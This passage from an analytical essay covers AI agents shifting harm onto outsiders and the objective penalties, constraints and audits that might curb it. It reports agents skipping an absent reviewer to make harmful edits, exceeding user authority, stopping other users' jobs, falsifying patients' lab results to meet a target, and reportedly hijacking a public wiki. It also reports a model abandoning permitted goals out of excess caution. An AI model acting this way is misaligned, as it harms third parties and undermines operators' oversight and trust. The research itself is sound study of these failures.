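The losses of the rival and the workers are externalities, but the manufacturer's loss is not, because the manufacturer gave the agent its authority. Darapaneni and colleagues instead treat all of these parties as outside the arrangement.

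This kind of harm is hard to control because it has several causes and it repeats. The causes include the vendor's page, the model that followed it and the monthly review that came too late, so it is difficult to decide who should pay even where developers are liable. Unlike a clerk who misreads a page and places one bad order, an agent keeps placing bad orders based on the page until someone stops it.

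The same book gives a formula for how much to leave to an agent. Let a be the share of actions that no person reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β a measure of how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions:

cost per action = c(1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

Everyone's combined losses are lowest when the operator leaves a share (c − h) ÷ (2βh) of actions unreviewed, if that value lies between 0 and 1. For example, if a review costs 10 rupees (c), the harm is 8 rupees (h) and β is 1.5, the operator should leave about 8% of actions unreviewed.

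Now suppose the operator pays only 3 of the 8 rupees and outsiders bear the rest. The cheapest share of actions for the operator to leave unreviewed rises to 78%. Compared with leaving 8% unreviewed, this saves the operator about 2 rupees an action and costs outsiders about 8. As in the pace example, the operator takes too much risk because it pays for only part of the harm. The numbers are invented, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured the real ones.

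### Favors that break an absent team's service

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, measured harm to outsiders directly. Their main experiment works like this:

1. Two agents running on the same model do separate programming tasks in a shared set of files. Each earns points only for its own task.
2. Each agent can edit the files it owns. It has to send any other change to a reviewer, who approves only changes that harm nobody.
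3. Other teams rely on some of the same files, but they are absent and can't object.
4. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer is unavailable for the next ten. In each of these, one agent needs a change to a file that the other owns.

The researchers call the change a favor when the owner makes it without review. Nothing in the instructions or the scoring encourages this. Some tasks also contain a trap, in which the obvious change breaks an absent team's service but a safe change would work just as well. A favor counts as harmful if the absent team's tests fail and then pass once the researchers undo it, which is good evidence that the favor caused the harm.

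The table gives results for 500 tasks per model in each of two versions, one with safe tasks as warm-ups and one with traps.

| Model | Tasks with a favor (safe / trap warm-ups) | Favors on trap tasks that did harm (safe / trap warm-ups) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 70.2% / 67.2% | 49.7% / 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.4% / 41.8% | 70.3% / 52.3% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 43.2% / 34.0% | 75.2% / 42.5% |
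| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.0% / 29.2% | 0.0% / 1.4% |

Overall, 43.7% of favors on trap tasks harmed an absent team. In about half of all favors, the owner acted on a request addressed only to the reviewer. Three of the models caused harm less often after trap warm-ups, perhaps because the agents' history then included the reviewer's handling of similar requests.

Claude Sonnet 5.5's results show that an agent can help another without harming outsiders, though it also did the fewest favors in this experiment. In a second experiment, based on real open-source software, it did favors on 89% of tasks, the most of any model, but the researchers did not measure harm there.

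Strictly speaking, most of these harmful favors do not meet the three-part test. The agent completed the task and left the absent team worse off, but a safe change would also have completed the task, so the harm did not help. These cases are closer to the robot breaking the vase than to a picking rate that strains workers' backs. A harmful favor would meet the test if the safe change took more steps than the agent had left. The distinction matters because an operator can remove unnecessary harm without losing any output.

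#### Penalties, feedback and rules

The researchers then tried several remedies, all with GPT-6-Luna. They tested the first set only on trap tasks, with 200 tasks per condition. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Condition | Tasks with a favor | Favors that did harm | Tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
| Penalty for harming the absent team | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
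| Feedback listing edited files after a failure | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% |
| Feedback identifying the change that caused the failure | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% |

The penalty halved the harm, but the agent that needed help completed fewer tasks (70.5%, down from 77.5%). Feedback that identified the harmful change reduced harm by almost as much, and that agent completed more tasks (83.5%). The small differences between the remedies could be due to chance. About one in six trap tasks ended in harm even with the best remedy.

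The effect of explicit rules depended heavily on whom they restricted. In this experiment, agents with no extra rule did favors on 86% of tasks. Under a rule to send requests only to the reviewer, agents still did favors on 61% of tasks because owners could read the requests in a shared channel, and the share of favors that did harm stayed at about 44%. A rule to edit only the files needed for one's own task ended favors.

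The second rule protects the absent teams, but an agent that needs a change has to wait for the reviewer. An operator that counts only finished tasks will see the delay but not the harm the rule prevents, so it may be tempted to drop the rule. Faster reviews would reduce that temptation.

### An operator's target against people's safety

In other experiments, the harmful option does score higher. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gives models 1,428 management scenarios, each with one option that meets the operator's goal but harms people and another that spares them but performs worse. In one scenario, the model manages a farm, and the option that meets its target injures farm workers. Choosing that option passes the three-part test by design, although the workers are fictional.

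A model might spare people only because it avoids any option that sounds harmful. To check this, the researchers added 1,012 scenarios in which only cheap, replaceable objects get damaged, so the sensible choice is to meet the goal.

| Model | Spared people | Met the goal when only objects were at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.9% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 97.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 56.0% | 84.6% |
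| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87.5% | 44.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 12.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4 protected people in almost every scenario, but it also gave up its goal about 87% of the time when objects such as furniture were at risk. This much caution can reduce safety as well as output, because an operator may respond by pushing the model harder toward its goal. When Simhi and colleagues added a prompt stressing the goal's importance, some models' scores for sparing people fell by ten points or more.

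The models could recognize harm, since their ratings of how harmful the options were agreed with people's, but they misjudged how much weight to give it. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and chose between two written options, so the percentages don't measure how current agents behave when they choose their own steps.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios in a simulated computer system, each with a performance target that conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one scenario, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial is told to invite at least 50 eligible people a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. An agent running on Minimax-M2.7 falsified the lab results of the other 25.

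This case passes the test if joining the trial is dangerous for unsuitable patients. The agent met its target, whereas an honest agent could have invited only 30 people. Honest screening would have spared 25 people the risk. Nobody told the agent to falsify anything, and its instructions required it to recruit only patients who met the medical criteria.

Agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 committed no serious rule violations in 80 runs, while those running on Grok-4.20 committed them in 62.8% of runs. For most of the models, the rate was at least 25%. The wording of the target made some difference. Models misbehaved only when directly ordered to reach the target in 50 scenario pairs, and only when told that reaching it was desirable in 30.

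Eleven models committed serious violations. When the researchers later asked each of them to judge its own violations, seven rated at least 82% as unethical. Teaching a model what counts as wrong may therefore do little to prevent violations if the model still puts its target first when it acts.

Better models may not solve the problem. When Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors, the rate of serious violations fell in five cases and rose in four. The increases for the Grok and GPT models were too large to put down to chance. Claude Opus 4.7's record is more encouraging, but it covers only 40 scenarios, so the model's true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%.

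### When each user has a separate agent

Other users can be outsiders too. If several people each have an agent and the agents share a budget or calendar, each person is an outsider to every agent but their own.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone, across 77 scenarios and up to five models. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the highest possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

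The agents also failed at their own users' tasks, so most of this loss is not risk displacement. As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16 members, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

Some of the agents' behavior fits the pattern. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents averaged 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did it. The computing budget is fixed, so stopping one person's job frees computing time for another's. If an agent uses that time to finish its own user's work, its behavior fits the pattern.

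Runs with this kind of interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. The jobs that agents stopped may often have been less important, and a fair coordinator might have stopped them too. But a score for the whole group doesn't show the loss to the person whose job an agent stopped without warning.

#### Protecting the wrong person

A second setting shows that avoiding harm to outsiders is sometimes wrong. Agents tried to book urgent patients into a full clinic calendar, which meant rebooking someone who had a routine appointment. When teams of Opus 5 agents missed an urgent patient's deadline, it was usually because they had booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. This spared the routine patient some inconvenience but left the urgent patient in more danger.

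Clearer instructions solved most of the problem. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to act on information from other callers, to book before ending the call, and not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit. With these instructions, the urgent patient was seen in time and the displaced patient got a new appointment in 95.3% of cases, up from 70.5% and compared with 84.3% for the coordinator.

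A third setting involved shared food orders and travel bookings. One user made a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, and the coordinator honored such requests about twice as often as the teams did. The request had nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in roughly a third to a half of cases the agent ordered before reading it.

The researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The request survived in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% when the same cases were rerun without the check. The check therefore probably accounts for much, but not all, of the improvement.

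#### Teams with a shared business goal

Giving agents a common goal can improve their coordination but make outcomes worse for outsiders. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares teams with single agents on consulting and software tasks. On average, the teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics. Human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

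One intensive-care task concerned sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Single agents tended to put more weight on keeping the share of missed cases low than teams did. Patients whose sepsis goes unnoticed fall outside whatever goal the teams favored instead.

### Broken permissions and harm to outsiders

Many tests of agents measure whether they stay within the authority they were given, which is often a poor guide to whether they harm outsiders.

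*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a user who asks an agent which emails she could delete. The agent deletes some itself. They were only promotions, so nobody loses anything important, but the agent has exceeded its authority.

The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of this kind and ran them with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three software frameworks. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across setups, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall.

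Researchers compared 91 pairs of tasks to find out whether agents hold back when harm would follow. Exceeding the agent's authority caused direct harm to safety or privacy in only one task of each pair. Agents exceeded their authority at a rate of 17.9% when this would cause such harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be chance. Possible harm therefore did little to restrain the agents. The harm could fall on the user as well as on outsiders, so 17.9% is not a rate of harm to outsiders.

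Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority less often (14.0% of runs, against 21.6%). Asking may help, or agents may ask more often in tasks where they are already less likely to overstep. Either way, asking can't fully protect outsiders, because the user may approve something that harms them.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) measures a cost that falls mainly on the user. Lia and Dipta took 618 tasks in simulated apps and added everyday problems, such as a message from a friend asking for a change to the task, or a payment error that doesn't show whether the money went through. With all the problems present, the average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%.

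Irreversible effects outside the scope of the task rose from 1.5% of runs to 20.0%, which is the study's most relevant result for outsiders. The study doesn't separate effects on the user from effects on others, but it does show how a success score can miss either kind of harm. One agent paid a coworker $200 twice and still passed, because the scoring checked the recipient and size of each payment but not the number of payments.

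In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found a similar gap in customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. Agents broke a procedure in between 27% and 78% of the successes the original benchmark reported, for example by giving the customer false information about company policy.

Checking permissions can also miss harm. In the experiment with absent teams, the software let agents edit only the files they owned, so every harmful favor was within their technical permissions. The table shows what we can learn about outsiders from each study.

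| Study | What it counts | Does it measure harm to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues | Failures in an absent team's service | Yes, in simulated software |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Results for a group of users, and interference between their agents | Partly, because the outsiders are other users |
| Simhi and colleagues | Choices that would harm people | Yes, but only in written scenarios |
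| Li and colleagues | Serious violations of ethical, legal or safety rules | Only in some scenarios |
| Zhang and colleagues | Actions beyond the agent's authority | No |
| Lia and Dipta | Failed tasks and irreversible effects | Not separately from harm to the user |
| Cao and colleagues | Successes that broke a procedure | No |

None of these experiments shows how often agents harm outsiders in ordinary use. The researchers built most of the scenarios to create a conflict, and real tasks may rarely contain one. But a real agent may run thousands of times, so even a low rate could hurt many people.

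### A hijacked wiki

Agents have also affected real outsiders. Paliskara and colleagues cite news reports that OpenAI agents hijacked a public German wiki in spring 2026 and that the incident stayed secret for weeks. They describe the agents as causing serious harm while sharing the goal of solving a security task.

The people who ran and used the wiki were outside that goal. These agents left them worse off than agents that stayed in their own test environment would have, which meets the second part of the test. The secrecy made this worse, because people who don't know about an incident can't protect themselves or ask for compensation.

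The other two parts depend on whether the agents solved their task and whether taking over the wiki helped them do it. If it helped, the agents displaced risk onto the wiki's users, but if they would have done as well without it, the takeover was a side effect, like most of the harmful favors. OpenAI could find out by running the same agents on the same task many times in a sealed copy of the environment, with and without a copy of the wiki, and comparing their success rates.

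## Writing outsiders' safety into the objective

An operator that finds its system harming outsiders can change the objective. A penalty lowers the system's score for the harm it causes, and a constraint rules out any plan whose harm exceeds a limit. Both require a measure of harm that a computer can calculate, and each measure proposed so far can miss some people or some injuries.

### Penalizing every change

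The most general method penalizes a system for changing its surroundings at all. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give the usual form:

reward = task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

Here d measures how much the actual state differs from a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the system had done nothing, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that difference.

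With this method, nobody has to list every vase and socket in advance. However, the penalty doesn't depend on who is affected. Suppose a warehouse robot needs floor space and can either move ten boxes to an empty shelf or push one pallet in front of a fire door. If d counts the objects moved, the penalty is 10β for moving the boxes and β for pushing the pallet, so the robot blocks the door.

More refined penalties measure lost possibilities. Relative reachability, for example, measures how many states the system can no longer reach as easily as before, so it penalizes breaking a vase more than moving it. But it considers only what the system itself can do. A robot that can lift a pallet incurs no penalty for leaving it at a fire door, even though a person who can't lift it may be trapped.

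Such penalties also require the system to observe the whole state of its surroundings. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), this has limited them to fairly simple settings such as gridworlds, which are small simulated maps divided into squares.

A narrower penalty can work in more realistic settings. Choudhury and colleagues penalized agents for breaking an absent team's service. This halved the harm, and the agents that owned the files still finished 98–99% of their own tasks. But the researchers knew whom to protect and had tests that showed when the service broke.

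### Rewarding the system for other people's prospects

Instead of penalizing change, Alamdari and colleagues reward a system for leaving other people able to do well. In their basic model, the system finishes its task and other people then use the same surroundings. When the system reaches a final state s′, it receives:

reward = α₁ × r₁(s, a, s′) + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

- r₁ is the ordinary task reward for taking action a in state s and arriving at s′.
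- V is a value function, which gives the total future reward that someone can expect starting from s′.
- P(V) is the probability that a particular value function is the right one, because the system does not know exactly what other people want.
- γ discounts future rewards.
- α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients", the weights on the system's own reward and on everyone else's.

Before the final state, the system receives only α₁ × r₁. If α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0, it has its original objective.

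One of their gridworld experiments has two agents act at the same time. Both need the same key to enter a factory and make a box. Each step carries a one-point penalty, and the first agent's reward includes the second agent's reward multiplied by α₂.

| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
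| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once the weight α₂ exceeds 1/90. By waiting, it loses another 8 points and saves the second agent 8, so waiting is worthwhile only if α₂ exceeds 1.

#### Choosing whose prospects count

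The sum in the formula can hide a large loss to one person behind small gains to others. Alamdari and colleagues offer several replacements:

- **The worst case.** The system counts only the value function that gives s′ the lowest value, which guards against rare disasters.
- **No credit for helping.** The system loses reward for making people worse off than they were at the start, but gains nothing for making them better off.
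- **Separate weights.** Each person or group has its own coefficient.
- **The worst-off person.** The system counts the expected return of whoever would do worst.

In another example from the same paper, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for several others. If its objective includes the sum of the others' outcomes, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If the objective includes the worst outcome among them instead, it leaves the doll where the longest walk is shorter. If it gets no credit for helping, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one agent worse off.

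Giving outsiders separate weights in the objective can shift a burden from one to another. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2024) describes a robot whose shortest route crosses Alice's flower garden. Alice loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through it. With a weight of 1 on Alice, the robot walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence, because keeping another person, Bob, off the flowers is now worth 200 points. The fence forces Bob to take the longer path.

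#### Estimating what other people want

All of these versions need value functions for the people affected, and Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain realistic ones. A system might also delay finishing its task to avoid a penalty that applies only at the end.

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, let the system estimate other agents' interests from its own experience. It imagines swapping places with another agent and calculates:

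value = w × own value + (1 − w) × own value in the other's place

The weight w measures selfishness. In a simulated room where a robot and a cat could hurt each other, robots with a lower w hurt the cat less often. They also took longer to learn to survive, because hurting the cat removed the only danger in the room.

Swapping places works only for harms that the system can suffer too. Software that sets a picking rate has no body, so swapping places with pickers would give it no information about their back pain.

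### Harm that several systems cause together

A system that is harmless alone can cause harm when several operate together. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) gives the example of warehouse robots carrying large shelves. One robot in a narrow corridor causes little trouble, but several at once block the corridor for the people who work there.

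In their method, a central monitor calculates one penalty for the group and divides it among the robots. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formulas are:

bᵢ = ½ × (R* + R − Rᵢ)

robot i's penalty = R × bᵢ ÷ (the sum of b for all robots)

R is the group's current penalty and R* is the highest possible one. Rᵢ is the lowest penalty robot i could have achieved for the group, for example by carrying a smaller shelf.

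Suppose R* is 10 and R is 6. Robot A could have lowered the penalty to 2, but robot B could not have changed it. Then b is 7 for A and 5 for B, so A receives a penalty of 3.5 and B receives 2.5, which is 42% of the total even though B could not have prevented any of it. That may be acceptable for planning robots' routes, but it would be a poor way to divide blame among people.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested their method with two real robots in a layout that made some side effects unavoidable. With no mitigation, side effects occurred in 40.3% of the states the robots encountered. This fell to 10.3% with their method but rose to 46.8% with a considerate reward they had adapted for several robots. They explain that each robot became less cautious because it received only part of the penalty. This was a small test of an adapted version, so it doesn't show that considerate rewards usually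 fail with several robots.

The method depends on a monitor that knows the penalty for every combination of actions. A warehouse operator could probably provide one for its own robots. Providing one for agents that belong to different users would be harder, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that groups of agents that form on their own may have no team lead. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes market-based mechanisms for measuring and controlling the harm that such agents cause, but someone would still have to run the market.

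### Comparing harm with what would have happened otherwise

A penalty based only on results can't distinguish harm that a system caused from harm that would have happened anyway. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate the problem with a disease that kills half of untreated patients:

- Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. In total, 80% survive.
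- Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%.

Both treatments have the same survival rate, but half of the people treatment 2 kills would have lived without it. Treatment 2 therefore harms 10% of patients, while treatment 1 harms nobody.

To calculate harm, Richens and colleagues compare each outcome with what might have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment:

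harm = Σ P(y\* given what happened) × max{0, U(y\*) − U(y)}

U(y) is how good the actual outcome y is for the person. P is the probability that the default action would have led to outcome y\*. Taking the maximum with zero means only losses count. The system then maximizes U − λ × harm, where a higher λ gives harm more weight.

#### The drug-dose result

Richens and colleagues applied this to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a statistical model based on several randomized trials. The dose with the greatest average benefit was 19.3 milligrams a day. With λ set to 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 milligrams. They found that lowering the dose could cut harm by half while reducing the benefit by 0.2%, or cut harm by 90% while reducing the benefit by 2%.

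In this calculation, harm means that a patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug. Other side effects are not included, so the result can't identify the safest dose. It does show that pursuing the last small gain in an objective can cause a large share of the harm.

Richens and colleagues also prove that any objective based only on actions and outcomes can fail after conditions change. If the person cares enough about the outcome and the system has at least two alternatives to the default, some change will lead the system to choose needlessly harmful actions, even if it retrains. They don't show how likely such a change is.

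#### Problems with applying it to outsiders

The result depends on the default action. In the pace example, suppose an operator who bears 25% of injury costs chooses today's pace of 80 extra items an hour as the default. Then no pace up to 80 counts as harmful, so the penalty gives the software no reason to slow down. If the default is the comfortable pace, all the extra injuries from a faster pace count as harm.

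The definition also covers only one person. If an operator adds everyone's welfare together before comparing outcomes, a gain of 1 for each of ten customers outweighs one worker's loss of 5, and the total shows no harm. To protect outsiders, the operator has to calculate harm separately for each person and then add up the losses.

Finally, the calculation requires a causal model of how pace affects injuries, because nobody can observe the same picker working the same shift at two speeds. Amazon's research teams disagreed about that effect.

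### Sharing risk on the road

Self-driving cars are a practical test of these ideas because every maneuver divides risk between the car and other road users. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) presented a planner that aims to distribute this risk fairly. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that it estimates risk only from the car's perspective. A cyclist would be hurt much more than a car's passengers in the same collision, and a driver may not see a car passing through a blind spot.

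Tolksdorf and colleagues define risk as the expected severity of a collision and compare three objectives:

- **Egoistic:** the car minimizes its own average risk from the other road users.
- **Altruistic:** it minimizes the average risk that it creates for them.
- **Collective:** it minimizes (egoistic risk + altruistic risk) ÷ 2.

Each objective also gives weight to travel efficiency. In one simulated left turn at a junction, the egoistic car turned ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the other two stopped to let that vehicle pass.

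Across 683 simulated scenarios, the collective objective lowered the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic objective, and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic objective had the highest total risk because it put so much on the car.

These results come from simplified traffic. The other vehicles did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other road users were about its path. The calculation also leaves out collisions between other road users, such as a crash between two vehicles behind the car after it brakes.

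Even the collective objective can favor a plan that shifts risk from some road users to others, because it averages risk over all of them. Suppose a car can choose between two plans that are equally safe for its passengers. The first puts a risk of 1 on each of three drivers and a cyclist. The second puts no risk on the drivers and 3.6 on the cyclist. The average risk to the four is 1 under the first plan and 0.9 under the second, so the car chooses the second.

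### Limiting harm for each group

A constraint can rule out a transfer like this by setting a separate limit for each group:

maximize J, subject to H₁ ≤ c₁, H₂ ≤ c₂, and so on

The system maximizes J, its score on the operator's objective, while keeping each group's expected harm, H, within that group's limit, c. Suppose one delivery route causes 3 injuries to couriers and 1 to pedestrians per 10,000 trips, while another causes 1 to couriers and 3 to pedestrians. If the limit were an average of 2 injuries per group, both routes would be allowed, and a platform could protect its couriers by choosing the route that injures more pedestrians. A limit of 2 for each group rules out both routes, so the platform has to find a safer one or allow more time.

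Limits on expected harm can also allow rare disasters. Suppose one schedule causes 1 unit of harm in each of 100 shifts, while another causes 100 units in one shift and none in the rest. Both average 1 unit per shift, but over the worst five shifts the first averages 1 and the second averages 20. Adding a limit on average harm in the worst 5% of shifts, for example 5 units, would rule out the second schedule.

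Like Soteria's injury threshold, a constraint lets the operator turn each safety improvement into more speed unless someone lowers the limit as well.

Sometimes no plan meets every limit. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar give the example of a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians when every road to its destination has puddles. The operator then has to decide whether the car should slow down, stay parked or break the limit.

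### Charging the firm for a faster pace

In the pace example, charging the firm for the three-quarters of the injury cost that its objective leaves out lowers the pace from 80 extra items an hour to 50.

The charge depends on measuring injuries correctly. If the measured cost is half the true cost, the charge covers only 0.375 of the true cost. The firm already pays a quarter, so it bears 0.625 of the true cost in total and chooses 100 ÷ (1 + 0.625), or about 62.

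A limit on injury costs has the same problem. A limit of 125 would also bring the pace down to 50 if the firm measured those costs correctly. If it measures only half of them, it can stay within the limit at a pace of about 71, where the true injury cost is 250.

| What restrains the firm | Extra items an hour | Injury cost | Total gain, firm and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own quarter of the cost | 80 | 320 | 160 |
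| A limit, with half the cost measured | 71 | 250 | 207 |
| A charge, with half the cost measured | 62 | 189 | 237 |
| A charge or a limit, measured correctly | 50 | 125 | 250 |

Even the faulty charge recovers most of the lost value. It does better than the faulty limit in this example, though other costs or a stricter limit could reverse that.

#### Stopping short of the maximum

An operator can also reduce harm by accepting slightly less than the best possible score. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method that puts the main task first but allows a fixed loss on it, called slack. The system uses the slack to reduce side effects as much as it can.

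At a pace of 80, the firm's gain reaches its maximum of 400. If the firm gives up 5% of that gain, it can slow to about 62 and cut the injury cost by 40%, from 320 to 193. This is because the gain changes little near its maximum, while injuries are still rising quickly. The drug-dose result follows the same pattern.

This method doesn't need an exact penalty for an injury, but the software's model must still represent a slower pace as safer. Saisubramanian and colleagues also warn that the method is unsuitable for safety-critical harm because it puts the task first, so the harm remains if the operator allows too little slack.

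### When a limit moves the burden elsewhere

Research on the minimum wage suggests that firms that can't cut costs in one way may cut them in another, though this research doesn't cover AI. According to the Upjohn Institute's *Higher minimum wages bring an unexpected cost* (2026), a 10% rise in California's minimum wage was associated with about 4% more injuries among low-wage workers, or roughly two more per 1,000 workers a year.

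*Minimum Wages and Workplace Injuries* (Davies, Park and Stansbury, 2026), which covers 2000 to 2019, estimates that a 10% increase in the minimum wage raises injuries by 7.2% in a fully exposed occupation. The 2024 draft, which estimated 11%, counts an occupation as fully exposed if every worker in it earns less than 1.3 times the local minimum. The draft uses more than 13 million workers' compensation claims and compares more exposed occupations with less exposed ones in the same metropolitan area and year, so a local boom that affected all occupations equally would not explain the result.

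Injuries from repeated physical strain also rose nearly twice as much as injuries overall, according to the draft. This suggests that employers demanded faster work, although they may also have cut safety spending.

LaFiandra and Schwab (2023), in *A higher minimum wage promotes workplace safety*, reached the opposite conclusion for American restaurants. Higher pay can make work safer if experienced people stay longer. But LaFiandra and Schwab rely on differences in when places raised their minimum wage, which makes it harder to rule out other local changes. Davies and colleagues also cite two other studies that found more injuries after minimum wage increases.

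Davies and colleagues estimate that the added risk offsets about 19% of the benefit of higher wages, so workers still gain overall. In *Minimum Wage Increases and Workplace Injuries*, Quaadgras suggests combining wage increases with stronger enforcement of safety rules.

The same thing could happen if an operator limits only one cause of harm. Project Elderwand's proposed limit works out to about 216 picks an hour. If Amazon enforced only that hourly limit and raised pickers' working time from nine hours to eleven, a picker could make 2,376 picks in a shift, almost as many as the average that the team wanted to reduce. A limit on total strain would prevent this. The operator would also need to count injuries in other jobs, in case it moved the heaviest lifting to them.

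### Who sets the weights

Every method needs someone to choose a number, such as a caring coefficient, a limit or a default pace. An operator that chooses the numbers alone can set them so leniently that the system's behavior doesn't change. Alamdari and colleagues warn that a designer could even set the coefficients to harm people on purpose, or to treat them unfairly.

People also measure gains and losses on different scales, so equal coefficients don't guarantee equal treatment. The 2024 paper suggests giving more weight to groups that would do worse, or letting the members of each group vote on its shared values. Pickers at one warehouse could vote on how to trade speed against breaks. The pedestrians a courier might meet next month can't easily vote, so a city government may have to set the limit on risk to them.

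The exact weight often matters little. In the experiment with the key, the first agent behaved the same way for every weight between 1/90 and 1. People who disagree strongly about how much an outsider's safety is worth could still agree to require protections that impose little burden. They would need a more precise weight for protections whose burden is about as large as their benefit.

### Harms that nobody listed

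Designers cannot predict every injury that an objective should penalize. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a woman in South Korea whose hair got caught in a robot vacuum cleaner while she slept on the floor. A penalty for knocking over furniture would not have prevented her injury. The problem became known only after people in Asia began to use the product.

An operator can collect reports of harm after release and update the objective, but this has several weaknesses:

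- People have to suffer or notice the harm before the system can learn from it.
- Their reports may be late or biased, and collecting them costs money.
- The system may lack the information it needs to avoid the harm. A robot that can't tell a rug from a bare floor can't learn to avoid dirtying rugs.
- Major changes may require the operator to suspend the system and test it again.

An operator should also expect to revise the objective more than once. After the operator adds a penalty for back injuries, the software may find a way of working that strains the wrists instead.

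Sometimes it's easier to change a system's surroundings than its objective. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) propose that a person watch what the system does and then make small changes, such as moving a rug out of a robot's path. The person chooses the change whose reduction in harm most exceeds its cost.

A warehouse operator could put a step stool at every station, so that using one takes a picker almost no time. But Saisubramanian and Zilberstein assume that the system's user usually makes such changes. If outsiders have to rearrange their own surroundings to stay safe, the operator has shifted another burden onto them.

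### Whether an operator has reason to adopt any of this

In the pace example, the firm could include the full injury cost in the objective of the software that sets the pace, without paying anyone extra. The software would then set a pace of 50. The firm's gain would fall by 56, from 400 to 344, while the injury cost left with workers would fall by 146, from 240 to 94. As with measuring injuries, the firm and its workers together would gain, but the firm would not.

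One solution is to pay the operator to avoid causing harm. In a simulation in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), an agent that learned only from its own rewards usually chose a fast action that caused pollution. A simple subsidy, set to cover the agent's cost of avoiding pollution, made it choose a cleaner detour more often and raised total welfare.

Workers in the pace example could likewise pay the firm 60 to slow down, and both sides would gain. But the people at risk would then pay for their own safety. Pedestrians would also struggle to organize a payment to every delivery platform in their city.

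If the law charges the firm for injuries instead, the firm loses 150 compared with today. The charge itself is 94, which could go to injured workers, and slowing down costs the other 56. A firm would probably resist such a charge, and would have a strong reason to record fewer injuries.

Some operators may adopt limited protections voluntarily, especially if these require little sacrifice. Tolksdorf and colleagues found that the collective objective could help a car make progress, because the car drove assertively when other road users could predict its path. But a buyer may not want a car that accepts 8% more risk to protect strangers. If a rule required all manufacturers to protect people outside their cars, no company would lose customers to a rival for doing so.

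## Auditing for harm that the operator's figures leave out

An operator that has to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, but also a reason to keep them out of its figures. Even an honest operator can report a falling injury rate while people are hurt as often as before, because the injuries are now of a kind it doesn't count in its headline figure or happen to another company's workers.

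An audit for risk displacement looks for harm that has moved in these ways. Its findings depend heavily on the audit boundary, the set of people whose harm the audit counts.

### Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones

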